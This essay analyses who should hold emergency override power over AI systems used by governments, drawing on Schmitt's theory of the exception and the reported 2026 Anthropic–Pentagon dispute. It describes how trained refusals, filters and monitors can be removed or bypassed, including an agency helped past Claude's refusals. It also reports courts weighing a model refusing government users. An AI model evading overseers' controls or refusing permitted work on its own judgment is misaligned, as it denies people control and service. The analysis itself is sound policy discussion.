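# Who should hold emergency override authority over AI serving governments

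## What an emergency override of a government's AI is

An emergency override is a power to set aside an AI system's ordinary restrictions, or to halt the system, because someone claims an emergency. Who should hold that power has become a practical question because governments now do part of their work with privately built AI models that come with limits on their use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic announced an agreement to deliver a government version to all three branches of the federal government. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI announced a deal to run its models in classified military settings.

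Agencies seem to have given less thought to who may intervene once such a system is running. Arthur Sidney, a lawyer and former congressional chief of staff, complained in Nextgov's *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority* that federal policy focuses on fairness, transparency and accountability but doesn't settle who can "pause, question, override, or suspend" a system when conditions change. This is his own judgment and isn't based on a survey of agencies.

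The word "override" covers two different powers. A release override lets the system do something that its restrictions normally prevent, while a stop override slows, suspends or shuts down the system. Sidney is mainly concerned with stop overrides. He wants somebody inside each agency to be able to halt or narrow a tool without first going through legal, procurement and technical reviews. A mistaken stop leaves an agency without a tool, which can be serious if the tool runs a power grid, but people tend to notice quickly and can usually switch it back on. A mistaken release may leave no visible trace, and restoring the restriction does not undo it because officials keep what they have learned.

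The override holder is the person or body whose decision makes an override take effect. The operator is the government body that uses the system, and the developer is the company that built it.

### The 72-hour case

Suppose a country's agencies share one AI system, which may not track a resident without a judge's warrant for that person. The power fails in three regions. The president's office says that a cyberattack caused the failure and that conspirators at home helped the attackers. It asks the system to search everyone's phone-location and payment records for 72 hours. In the first hour, nobody can check the claim, because engineers cannot yet tell whether an attack or a fault caused the failure, and the president's office holds any evidence about conspirators.

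The case is invented, but this kind of search is plausible. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes that Congress approve the riskiest government uses of AI in advance. The essay describes a system that pools information several agencies already hold, including purchased data, camera footage, intelligence and mortgage applications. The system identifies possible crimes, obtains warrants for more information and decides whether to recommend prosecution. It would probably find thousands of real offences. A malicious government could then pursue its opponents and overlook its friends, and a defendant would struggle to prove selective prosecution. The 72-hour search carries a similar danger even if the emergency is real, because it covers three days of everybody's movements and purchases, including those of journalists, judges and opposition politicians.

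### Where a restriction can sit

The ban on tracking could come from the model's training, the software around the model, a contract or the law. Often it comes from several of these at once, and different people can change each one.

A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests. The restriction then lies in the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and no setting turns it off. To remove the restriction, someone must train the model further or replace it. Further training requires access to the weights, skilled staff and computing power, and it may disturb the model's other behaviour.

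The software around the model is easier to change. Filters can block some requests and answers, and access controls can keep the model out of a database, so in the 72-hour case it might have no connection to the phone records. Whoever administers the servers can change this software, perhaps in minutes. An agency may not know or care whether the model or the software around it is blocking a request. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners helped the agency get past the refusals, which amounted to a release without an emergency.

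A contract limits what the parties may do with an AI but doesn't change the AI itself. A developer's usage policy sets out what customers may use its AI for, and it usually binds them because they have agreed to it. The developer and customer can change it together, and the developer can grant an exception. Anthropic's policy for the Department of War, the name the US Department of Defense now uses, prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The District Court for the Northern District of California called it "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means and could not directly see how the department used the model. If a customer breaks such a term, the developer can end the contract or sue, but in the 72-hour case either step would probably come after the search.

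The remaining place is the law, which in this example requires a warrant for each person's records. A legislature can amend a statute, courts can reinterpret it, and a department can usually rewrite its own directives. Some rules also provide for a waiver, a written decision that suspends the rule in a given case.

Under an "any lawful use" clause, the government may use a model for whatever the law permits, without further limits from the developer. If a decree made the 72-hour search lawful, such a contract would no longer prohibit it either. The Department of War has demanded these clauses since January 2026, which led to litigation with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November 2026. OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" but maintains that its agreement ties use to the surveillance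 and weapons rules as they stood at signing, so later changes in the law would not loosen it. However, of the rules named in the clauses OpenAI published, only a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons carries the date of a particular version, so it seems debatable how well the surveillance terms would survive a change in the law.

*Law-Following AI* (2025), a law-review article, draws on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig to distinguish law, which threatens a sanction after an act, from the design of a technology, which can make the act difficult or impossible beforehand. The 72-hour search could therefore happen if only the barriers in training and software were removed, but all four would have to be removed for it to be lawful and not breach a contract. A stop override is simpler because cutting the system off at any one point is enough.

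### Why weights and servers decide the matter

If the developer objects to the search and the president's office orders it anyway, what happens next depends on whose machines the model runs on.

If the government holds a model's weights, the developer can object to how the model is used but has no stop override. The District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic's part in such deployments ends when it provides the model to the department or to a main contractor. Afterwards Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see the prompts that officials type into it. The government version includes a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The developer's only remaining control is whatever refusal it trained into the weights beforehand, and the holder of the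 weights can try to train that away.

OpenAI describes the opposite arrangement. The department can use its models only through the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI runs and updates, and company engineers with security clearances work alongside the government. OpenAI declined to put models on local military hardware, and it expects the cloud setup to let it verify independently that nobody crosses its limits. If OpenAI's account of its contract is accurate, a presidential order to release the system would have no effect until OpenAI's staff changed the software, either voluntarily or because someone forced them to.

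A contractor or cloud provider may host the model. In that case, the host's administrators operate the controls, and neither the developer nor the agency can act without them.

The developer's influence also depends on the timescale. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, asked the two sides in the Anthropic litigation whether the company could affect its models before or after delivery. Anthropic has no switch for controlling a model after delivery. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges held that the company shapes Claude's behaviour through training in each new version, and that the department cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". The California court gave more weight to the tests that the department and cloud providers run on each new model before approving it for use. Both points can be true.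 A government that relies on one supplier's updates for several years depends on that supplier's choices, though testing will catch some of the changes it dislikes. The next version hardly matters over 72 hours, when whoever runs the current version has control.

A statute could name a judge, a minister or a company as override holder, but it would have no effect if the people running the servers ignored it. One remedy is to make the software require the holder's approval before the search can start. Even then, someone who controls both the weights and the servers can run a copy without the check.

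### Five steps in an override

An override involves at least five steps, and one body may perform all of them or several bodies may divide them.

Somebody has to declare the emergency, which in the 72-hour case means asserting that an attack took place and that conspirators exist. Somebody also has to authorise the override by deciding that this emergency justifies this search. If the president's office does both, it judges its own claim. An authoriser outside the office can at least ask why the search must cover the whole country when the power is out in three regions.

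Engineers then carry out the decision by changing filters, opening databases or loading a different model. They have no formal authority over the decision, but an administrator who declines to act can block it until someone replaces him.

Ending the override takes more than a time limit. Access to the databases can expire automatically after 72 hours, but the lists that the system has produced will still exist, and somebody has to decide whether to delete them. Somebody must also have the authority to end the search early, for example if the power company finds in the tenth hour that a faulty transformer caused the failure. And if the president's office can renew the 72 hours by its own decision, the limit won't force the override to end.

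Review comes last and depends on arrangements that must be in place before the emergency. In a Nextgov commentary, Sidney calls for records that show who approved a system, what limits they set, what changed later and who chose to keep relying on the tool. He wants agencies' purchasing contracts to guarantee access to logs, notice of changes and the right to intervene, because an agency without these may be "buying functionality while surrendering control". Outside reviewers need access too. If only the president's office holds the logs of the 72-hour search, a court or a legislature can review only what the office hands over.

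### Human officials and obedient software

Governments had emergency powers long before computers, and they needed people to enforce them. According to the forum post *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, one percent of East Germany's population served as informants, in addition to the full-time staff of the Stasi, the secret police. It also describes how the Soviet KGB went through several purges to keep its staff loyal.

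O'Keefe treats this dependence on staff as one of the main checks on a president. Soldiers and civil servants have varied values and interests, which seldom match the president's entirely. They have their own duty to obey the law and lack many of the president's legal protections, so a subordinate who carries out a crime can face prosecution even where the president would not. *Law-Following AI* adds that American soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders, and that civil servants have a right to refuse them, though the exact extent of that right is unclear.

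None of this applies to software by default. O'Keefe warns that unless the law requires otherwise, developers could build government systems to be "unwaveringly obedient", with no fear of prison and no reputation to protect. One such system could also do far more harm than one corrupt official, because it could eventually do the work of entire bureaucracies. A single instruction would be enough to carry out a 72-hour search that once needed thousands of clerks, any of whom might have asked to see the warrants.

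Accountability after the fact may also weaken. *Law-Following AI* describes a hypothetical prison warden who unlawfully withholds a prisoner's medicine. The prisoner can sue a human warden under federal civil-rights law. If the warden were an AI system, the prisoner could not sue it under that law because it does not count as a "person", and may have no remedy if the state is immune from suit.

One can overstate the contrast. The US National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years, and most of the staff involved evidently went along with it. But the programme needed human staff, and in 2013 one contractor, Edward Snowden, gave documents about it to the press.

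Software can also be built to refuse. *Law-Following AI* proposes that governments use only systems designed to decline illegal instructions, and such a refusal could replace the clerk's. A release override on a shared system would come close to letting a president remove every civil servant's scruples at once, which no president can do now. Even without a release, a law-following system might soon comply, because a decree making the search lawful would remove its reason to refuse. O'Keefe acknowledges more generally that the law will always have gaps and that clever systems will be good at finding them.

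### Speed, legitimacy and capture

Possible override holders can be compared on three measures. The first is speed, meaning the time from the claim of an emergency to a decision. It excludes the time engineers need afterwards, which depends on where the restriction sits. Taking two days to decide on the 72-hour request may amount to refusing it. A holder who answers within the first hour cannot have checked anything, so they are deciding whether to trust the president's office.

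Legitimacy concerns who authorised the holder and whom the holder answers to. An elected president has a mandate from voters and answers to them and, under most constitutions, to a legislature and courts. A company's directors answer mainly to its owners. *Law-Following AI* similarly prefers limits drawn from enacted law to limits that developers choose, arguing that in a republic no other single source of values has as much legitimacy.

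Capture means that someone seizes, coerces or buys the override's holder, or packs it with loyalists. It also includes the case where the holder is itself the would-be abuser, which is easy to miss. If the president's office invented the conspirators and also holds the release override, it can use the override without having to coerce or bribe anyone.

The criteria often conflict. A duty officer with a password can decide in seconds and answers to a proper chain of command, but someone who wants to abuse the override has only one person to threaten. Requiring a second officer's approval makes coercion harder but delays the decision until that officer can be found.

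## Schmitt's claim that whoever decides the exception is sovereign

The German constitutional lawyer Carl Schmitt (1888–1985) began *Political Theology* (1922) with a definition: "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He meant the state of exception, a period when the authorities suspend ordinary legal limits because of an emergency. If he was right, a country that gives a judge or a company the override over its government's AI may have made that judge or company its real ruler.

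Schmitt's career is a reason for caution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, he sided with the Nazis after 1933 and defended Hitler's killings of political opponents, and scholars still argue over whether his theory inclined him to do so. Opponents of authoritarian rule also use his definition as a warning. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) uses his account of the exception but does not share his admiration for it. It quotes the historian Timothy Snyder, who wrote in 2019 that Schmitt "rightly maintained" that the state of exception leads from the rule of law to authoritarianism.

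### The argument of *Political Theology*

Schmitt doesn't number his steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can list in advance every emergency that a state may face, or the measures that each will require.
2. When the time comes, somebody must therefore decide whether an emergency exists and what to do about it.
3. No existing rule settles that decision. A constitution can at most name the person who takes it.
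4. Whoever takes it, free of anyone else's control, can suspend the whole legal order and is therefore the sovereign.

Schmitt's argument also assumes that courts and officials can apply general rules only in fairly normal conditions, and that "there exists no norm that is applicable to chaos". In a civil war, everyday law would give erratic results and get in the way of ending the conflict. Somebody has to judge whether conditions are normal enough for the law to apply, and Schmitt placed that person above the law. He didn't require the sovereign to hold a legal title. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he counted anybody who can in fact suspend the law and restore order as sovereign.

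Schmitt used "exception" more narrowly than many people who quote him. A police emergency measure or an emergency decree is not necessarily an exception. An exception requires "principally unlimited authority", enough to suspend the entire existing order.

A year earlier, in *Dictatorship* (1921), Schmitt had distinguished two kinds of emergency ruler. A commissarial dictator, such as the Roman dictator, receives a temporary commission to break ordinary rules so that the existing constitution can function again. A sovereign dictator sets the constitution aside and makes a new one in the people's name, as he thought the French revolutionary governments had done.

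Release overrides differ in the same way. In the 72-hour case, if the president's office searches the phone records for three days and then loses access, the old restriction is back in force. But the office would replace that restriction if it used the three days to retrain the model never to ask for a warrant again. It could announce either action with the same speech about a cyberattack, but the technical requests would differ, because the search needs a database connection and retraining needs the weights. An override holder could therefore approve the connection and refuse any change to the weights.

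### Whether anyone can list the emergencies in advance

It is hard to deny that no list made in advance can cover every emergency, but less follows from this than Schmitt thought. Governments usually make a lot of law in a crisis, because officials who must suddenly act differently need new instructions. They acquire most emergency powers over weeks or months, so a legislature that failed to foresee a pandemic can still write rules for it in the second month. The political theorist Nomi Lazar, in *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies*, rejects the division into norms and exceptions altogether and instead describes a "continuous landscape of risk and enablement".

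Schmitt's best answer is that he meant his claim to cover only extreme cases, and that a jurist who studies only ordinary crises will dismiss an extreme case as a mere disturbance. This protects the claim but limits it to few events, so it presumably would not apply to most requests to override a government's AI.

The people who run an AI system can list the restrictions that software, contracts and law place on it and decide whether anyone may lift each one, even though nobody can foresee every emergency in which a government might want to track residents. Restrictions trained into the model are harder to list because the model's refusals don't follow a written list.

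### Whether one person must decide

The Roman Republic is the usual counterexample. The historian Devereaux (2022), in *Collections*, counts about 70 men who served about 85 terms as dictator between 501 and 202 BC. By custom, the Senate advised that a dictator was needed, and a consul, one of the two chief magistrates, named another man to the post. The dictator served for at most six months. In "The Law of the Exception" (2004), John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino stress that the body that declared the emergency did not wield the emergency powers. Bruce Ackerman proposes that emergency powers lapse unless the legislature renews them by increasingly large majorities, which also keeps the executive from prolonging its own powers.

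Schmitt could reply that the Roman example only moves the question of who is sovereign from the dictator, whom he didn't regard as sovereign either, to those who appointed him. If the Senate saw an emergency and the consuls did not, one side had to give way. On this point Schmitt followed the sixteenth-century jurist Jean Bodin, who argued that if a prince had to consult a senate before suspending a law, prince and people would rule by turns, which Bodin thought absurd.

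The inference seems weak. People can share a power without taking turns at supreme rule, as the Romans did for three centuries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly points out that in many Western democracies today nobody could successfully suspend the whole of the law, yet these countries plainly have legal orders. It concludes that Schmitt must mean that a legal order without a sovereign can exist but can lose its legitimacy. This claim is a weaker objection to a shared override, which could work well without a sovereign behind it.

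Still, the Roman arrangement broke down. After 118 years without a dictator, Sulla (82–79 BC) and Caesar (49–44 BC), who both had armies, took the title outside the customary process. Van den Berge argues in *Roman Dictatorship* that informal limits had restrained earlier dictators more than formal legal ones had. Lazar (2013), in *Why Rome Didn’t Bark in the Night*, likewise finds that the Romans used the office cautiously while accepting it as legitimate. Such customs take generations to develop, so designers who copied the Roman separation for an AI system would have to rely much more on statutes and software.

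### Whether law binds the decision

Hans Kelsen, the Austrian jurist whom Schmitt attacks by name in *Political Theology*, denied that a legal order needs a sovereign outside it. On this view, officials get their power from legal rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops the point with "norms of competence", rules that settle who may interpret and apply other rules. An official's final decision can bind people even if it is wrong, but the official still holds an office created by law.

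Schmitt answers that a rule of competence establishes who decides but not what they should decide. A judge named as override holder still has to work out whether saboteurs or a faulty transformer caused the power failure. In a real collapse, people may also obey someone whom no rule appointed. Both points are fair, but they aren't enough to establish his claim. A rule of competence also limits which matters the judge may decide and for how long. A computer system can enforce part of that by checking whose approval a request carries, a check nobody could have built into the German army of 1922.

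Others argue that law still limits what the decider may do. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), the legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus holds that the commitment to legality survives an emergency and that officials can set up bodies to test the executive's claims. He also warns of "grey holes", procedures that look like legal control but leave the executive free to do almost as it likes. *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* adds that even the most extreme constitutional powers never subject a state wholly to one person's will, because formal powers are only part of how power works.

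An ancient version of this dispute concerns Cicero's maxim that the safety of the people is the supreme law. *The Safety of the People Is the Supreme Law*, the New Rambler Review's review of a book by the historian Benjamin Straumann, reports his reading that the consuls remained subject to fundamental law, even though the maxim sounds like a licence for them to do anything.

Schmitt would ask who applies the maxim. If the president's office alone decides what public safety requires, the maxim restrains its officials only as far as their own consciences do. This objection is persuasive against principles that no outside body enforces. It is weaker against Dyzenhaus, who wants someone else to examine the office's claim about public safety, though in the first hour of the 72-hour case the examiner would have little evidence.

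Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, concede more to Schmitt. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that legislators and judges lack the information and speed to control a president in a crisis, and mostly defer. They expect politics to constrain a president more effectively because a president needs votes and public trust.

Schmitt could accept this too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his sovereign needs the backing of a large and powerful constituency, and Brännström reads the definition similarly in *Carl Schmitt’s definition of sovereignty as authorized leadership*. But in a divided country, the backing of one side may be enough to suppress the other. If the supposed conspirators in the 72-hour case belong to an unpopular opposition party, the president's voters may welcome the search. Political control also depends on publicity, and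 voters can't object to a release they don't know about. Posner and Vermeule's argument therefore seems to fit stop overrides, which people tend to notice, better than release overrides.

### One listed act or anything at all

Schmitt's conclusion requires unlimited power, so whether it applies to an override depends on what the override can unlock. For example, a key might lift the warrant rule for phone-location data, only in the three regions without electricity and only for 72 hours. The holder decides whether to use the key, but others have already decided what it does. It doesn't let anyone read payment records, make arrests or postpone an election. Because the power is limited, this is not an exception by Schmitt's own definition.

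If an AI system does much of the government's work, whoever holds a master key that switches off every restriction on it decides both whether an emergency exists and what the state will do about it. That person comes close to Schmitt's sovereign, at least while the system runs and officials depend on it.

Schmitt considered time limits, mutual control and lists of emergency powers. He conceded that such limits would make the question of sovereignty "less significant" but denied that they would remove it. Even making the question less significant would be quite useful to someone designing an override.

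Schmitt also showed how a lawyer can argue around the limits a list seems to set. Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president take "necessary measures" to restore order and suspend seven articles on basic rights. Most jurists concluded that the president could suspend those seven articles and no others. Schmitt argued from the drafting history that the list limited only the suspension of rights, not the president's other measures. He classed the president's power as commissarial, since the constitution would survive it, but still interpreted it very broadly.

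People can argue in the same way over a contract or statute that lists the acts an override may permit. A technical lock is harder to reinterpret. A key that opens only the location database won't open the payment records, however someone reads the drafting history, although an administrator with enough access might open them by hand.

If each override permits only listed actions, an emergency may require one that nobody listed, such as taking control of private generators. Officials would then have to wait for new authority or find someone with a general override. Several limited overrides can also add up to a general one if the same holder has them all, so designers would need to limit how many one holder can use at once, as well as what each permits.

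### Whether a ban on overrides removes the decider

A government could avoid choosing an override holder by forbidding all release overrides. This takes the decision away from the people managing the crisis but gives part of it to whoever wrote the restriction and part to whoever can amend or interpret it.

In *AI and Constitutive Power*, published in Naked Punch, Vincent W.J. van Gerven Oei argues that a developer exercises sovereignty when it writes the restrictions on its AI. The argument draws on Schmitt through the philosophers Walter Benjamin and Giorgio Agamben. Agamben locates sovereignty in the capacity to establish or suspend a constitutional framework. Anthropic trains Claude on a document of values that it calls a constitution, and van Gerven Oei concludes that the company "has exerted sovereign power over its AI model".

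Controlling a model does not by itself give a company power over the government that uses it, because officials who dislike the company's rules can look for another model. Sanders and Schneier point out in *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* that the Pentagon has already deployed dozens of open-weight models, whose weights are public. But the alternatives have to be good enough. Compact's *Big Tech’s War on Democracy* observes that if Anthropic's systems are superior, American leaders may decide that they cannot do without them. Anthropic's rules would then constrain the government more, for as long as its systems stayed ahead.

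Officials may also control the restriction by controlling the rule it refers to. Lawfare found that OpenAI's published limits on autonomous weapons apply only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. It concludes that the real safeguard is a directive that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, "can rewrite at will". OpenAI maintains that the agreement freezes the rules at signing. If it doesn't, the secretary doesn't need an override because he can change the rule.

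The authority to interpret a rule is harder to assign. Someone has to decide whether counting the phones near a failed substation amounts to tracking residents. If nobody may override the system, the answer comes from the model's own classification or an engineer's filter.

*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) extends this worry to the emergency itself. It argues that officials who rely on algorithmic systems keep the formal right to command but lose the ability to identify an exception, because the systems treat unusual cases by statistical probability. The human ruler becomes "the passive consumer of a pre-processed reality". In the 72-hour case, the president's office might first learn of the supposed attack from a summary that the AI wrote. The system's design would have shaped the claim before any override holder saw it. How serious this is depends on what other sources officials have, such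 as a phone call to the power company.

So someone still decides under a ban, but does so before the emergency. Schmitt held that every legal order rests on a decision, which makes the author of a rule look much like the ruler in a crisis. But the timing matters a lot for the risk of capture. A legislature that adopts a ban in a quiet year doesn't know which party will later want it lifted, and has time to hear objections. A president who wants to lift the ban must then get it amended, which is slower and more public than frightening one duty officer. The drawback is that the response to a genuine emergency may also have to wait for an amendment.

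### Two holders who disagree

Suppose a release needs the approval of a minister and a judge, and the judge refuses. If a third body settles the dispute, somebody may question that body's authority, and a fourth will have to rule on it. Schmitt thought this regress ends with a person or body whose decision nobody can appeal. Kelsen ended it with a basic norm that lawyers presuppose when they treat the rest of the law as valid.

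In practice, a default can settle many of these disputes without a final decision-maker. If both holders must approve lifting a restriction, it stays in place when they disagree. Under k-of-n approval, it stays in place unless at least k of n named holders approve its release. For a stop override, designers could choose the opposite default and let either holder halt the system. A judge who refuses to authorize a search has the final say in that instance, but she can only block the search and cannot order one of her own, so it would be odd to call her sovereign.

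Somebody must choose the defaults, but they can do so before anyone claims an emergency. The harder dispute is over whether the default applies. The minister may say that the judge is part of the conspiracy, or that the statute requiring the judge's approval has lapsed. The engineers must then choose whose instructions to follow, and a court ruling helps only if the engineers, or the people who can replace them, accept it.

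### Control of the weights and servers

In *Anthropic and Alignment*, published in his newsletter Stratechery, Ben Thompson argues that disputes like this come down to power. He says international law lacks an enforcer with the necessary capability, so the stronger state decides who is right. For AI, this suggests that whoever controls the weights and servers makes the final decision. *Sovereign AI* (2025) applies Schmitt's definition to the related question of which parts of AI a country must control and which dependencies it can accept.

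*The Captured Exception*, an essay that applies Schmitt to American AI policy, describes a dispute in June 2026 that complicates the answer. On June 2, the US president signed an order disclaiming any mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days later, the commerce secretary wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use two of its new models. The company had no practical way to check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide that night. Anthropic physically controlled the models, but such control gives operators the final decision only if they will defy an order, and Anthropic complied.

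The essay argues that the government acted as Schmitt's sovereign by renouncing a general rule to keep its freedom to decide each case. It also presents the opposing view, that officials have long sent such letters to chip makers and that calling this Schmittian is melodrama. The opposing view seems stronger on the question of sovereignty, because the secretary invoked a power under an existing statute against two products, while Anthropic's other models kept running and the rest of the legal order stayed in place.

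The episode better fits Posner and Vermeule's picture of weak legal control. According to *The Captured Exception*, the statute exempts such decisions from the usual provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. House members of both parties asked for the legal and technical basis by June 26, but no written justification appeared. The essay also warns that a company with money and access could persuade officials to switch off a competitor's model.

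Foreign governments face a further problem. Ross Douthat's Straits Times column *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (2026) raises the prospect that the US government will control the on-off switch for models on which whole economies depend. With this stop override, Washington could cut off a foreign ministry's AI in the middle of an emergency, whatever that country's own law provided, but the override alone wouldn't let it make the system search anybody's records. A government that ran a model on its own servers would be much less exposed to such an order, but its courts and legislature would then have to rely on its own administrators to respect a refusal.

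## Override held by the AI developer

The developer is a natural candidate to hold the override because it wrote many of the restrictions that officials might want lifted in an emergency. It can act through training, its contract with the customer and the software around the model, or it can withdraw the service. The options it keeps depend largely on where the model runs.

### What remains on a classified server

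A trained refusal stays in the model wherever the government installs it. According to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic has disabled specific tasks in Claude, such as making nuclear or biological weapons, and has also trained it on general principles, such as respect for privacy and political freedom. The court says these restrictions have more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

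The developer cannot quickly remove a refusal that has been trained into a model, because it has to train a replacement model and wait for the department to test it. If such a refusal blocked something vital on the first night of a war, Anthropic probably couldn't remove it in time even if it wanted to.

A contract exception is much faster, since it takes only a phone call or an email from someone authorized to grant it. The parties can also write exceptions in advance. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Department of War was already looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. An exception also works on classified servers if nothing in the model or the software blocks the task. Enforcing the contract there is harder, because Anthropic would have to hear about a breach from an official, a contractor or a journalist.

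Safety software gives the developer control only if the developer runs it. In the commercial version of Claude, this software detects harmful activity and sometimes intervenes, but Anthropic has no such control over the government version.

The developer's main override for stopping a model is to withdraw it. A company that hosts its own model can cut off a customer in minutes, but Anthropic could only end support and stop supplying new versions for the department's classified systems. The government may also forbid a withdrawal. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude in February 2026, he gave some of them six months to do so and threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during that time.

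### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Anthropic's work with the Pentagon seems to have gone smoothly until autumn 2025. The Pentagon had given the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The California court found that the Pentagon did not at that time treat the company's bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans as a security risk.

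That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the department's AI platforms. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

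A military operation then added to the mistrust. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that the software company Palantir used Anthropic's technology during the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic employee asked Palantir about Claude's role in the raid. A Palantir executive took this as disapproval and alerted the Pentagon, though Anthropic denied expressing any concern. In court, the department cited what appears to be the same episode as evidence that Anthropic questioned its operations. Before the department took any action against Anthropic, Amodei told it that he had no objection to that use, which neither side disputes.

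Amodei met Hegseth on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The threats are hard to reconcile, since Hegseth would be calling Anthropic a danger while treating it as indispensable.

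On February 26, Amodei publicly refused. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Some agencies cut off Claude within hours.

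The formal designation followed on March 3. The next day, Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department, emailed Anthropic about a draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here". The department still told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break on February 27. In an internal memo published by the news site The Information, Amodei dismissed the deal's safety arrangements as "safety theater", though he was a rival writing after the break and may not have been impartial. If OpenAI runs the models and safety software itself, its staff would probably have more practical power than Anthropic's to delay a use in a sudden emergency, although blocking a lawful use might put the company in breach of its agreement.

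### Whether the military would have to call first

The dispute also led to a rare discussion of how a developer's override would work in an emergency. In early December 2025, Michael asked Amodei whether, if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could stop them, the company would refuse to help because of its ban on autonomous weapons.

The two sides disagree about the answer. People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called the claim that officials would need the company's permission "patently false", and said every version of its proposed contract would have allowed missile defence and similar uses. Sources familiar with Anthropic's view said it had offered an exemption for missile defence.

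Michael gave a similar account in a court declaration on March 24, 2026. He wrote that at a negotiating meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders said the department "would have to call Anthropic in real time" to get an exception to one of the company's red lines. He had described this in an earlier memo as an "approval role in the operational decision chain". The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies, but did not settle what Amodei said about missiles.

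Both accounts could be partly true. Amodei may have offered a written exemption for missile defence and suggested a phone call for unforeseen cases. Michael's declaration refers to exceptions in general and doesn't mention missiles, which fits this reading, but no published transcript confirms it.

If officers had to phone the company for permission, the company would hold the override, which is hard to defend when officers may have only minutes to respond. A written exemption takes the company out of the decision, because officers need only judge that a missile attack is under way. The Pentagon disliked exemptions too. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," an official told Albergotti. That objection is reasonable for threats that don't clearly fit the wording. Officers facing a swarm of armed drones, for example, should not have to work out whether "missile defense and similar uses"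 covers drones.

However, the call would have made no technical difference. Anthropic could not block the military from using a model it had already delivered, so officers could have used Claude against the missiles and argued about the contract later. It is hard to imagine the company suing them. If Claude's training had made it refuse, it would still have refused after Anthropic gave permission. The Pentagon's worry about permission therefore seems overstated, but it had better reason to worry about trained refusals. The remedy is to test the model on missile defence and have the developer correct any refusals before the military depends on it.

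### Two courts, two answers

On March 9, Anthropic sued in California and petitioned the D.C. Circuit, because the department had relied on two statutes with separate routes to judicial review. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 against the president's order, Hegseth's order and the designation under one of the statutes. The injunction took effect on April 2, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The department could still choose another supplier. The government appealed, and both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

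The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government and refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the other statute, a 2018 procurement law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the department obtains vital AI during a war.

In her final ruling on August 27, Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process and misapplied the statute. By then the department had stopped arguing that Anthropic could shut Claude down during an operation. It argued instead that the company might supply a "poisoned" new version, but Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would.

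On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the department. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to block uses the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

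Differences in the statutes' wording may partly explain the split. The law in the California case concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and Lin read it as aimed at covert acts. The 2018 law covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or function, which more easily includes a developer that openly trains a restriction into its model. If the ruling stands, developers risk exclusion from defence work by insisting on limits the department rejects and training their own limits into their models.

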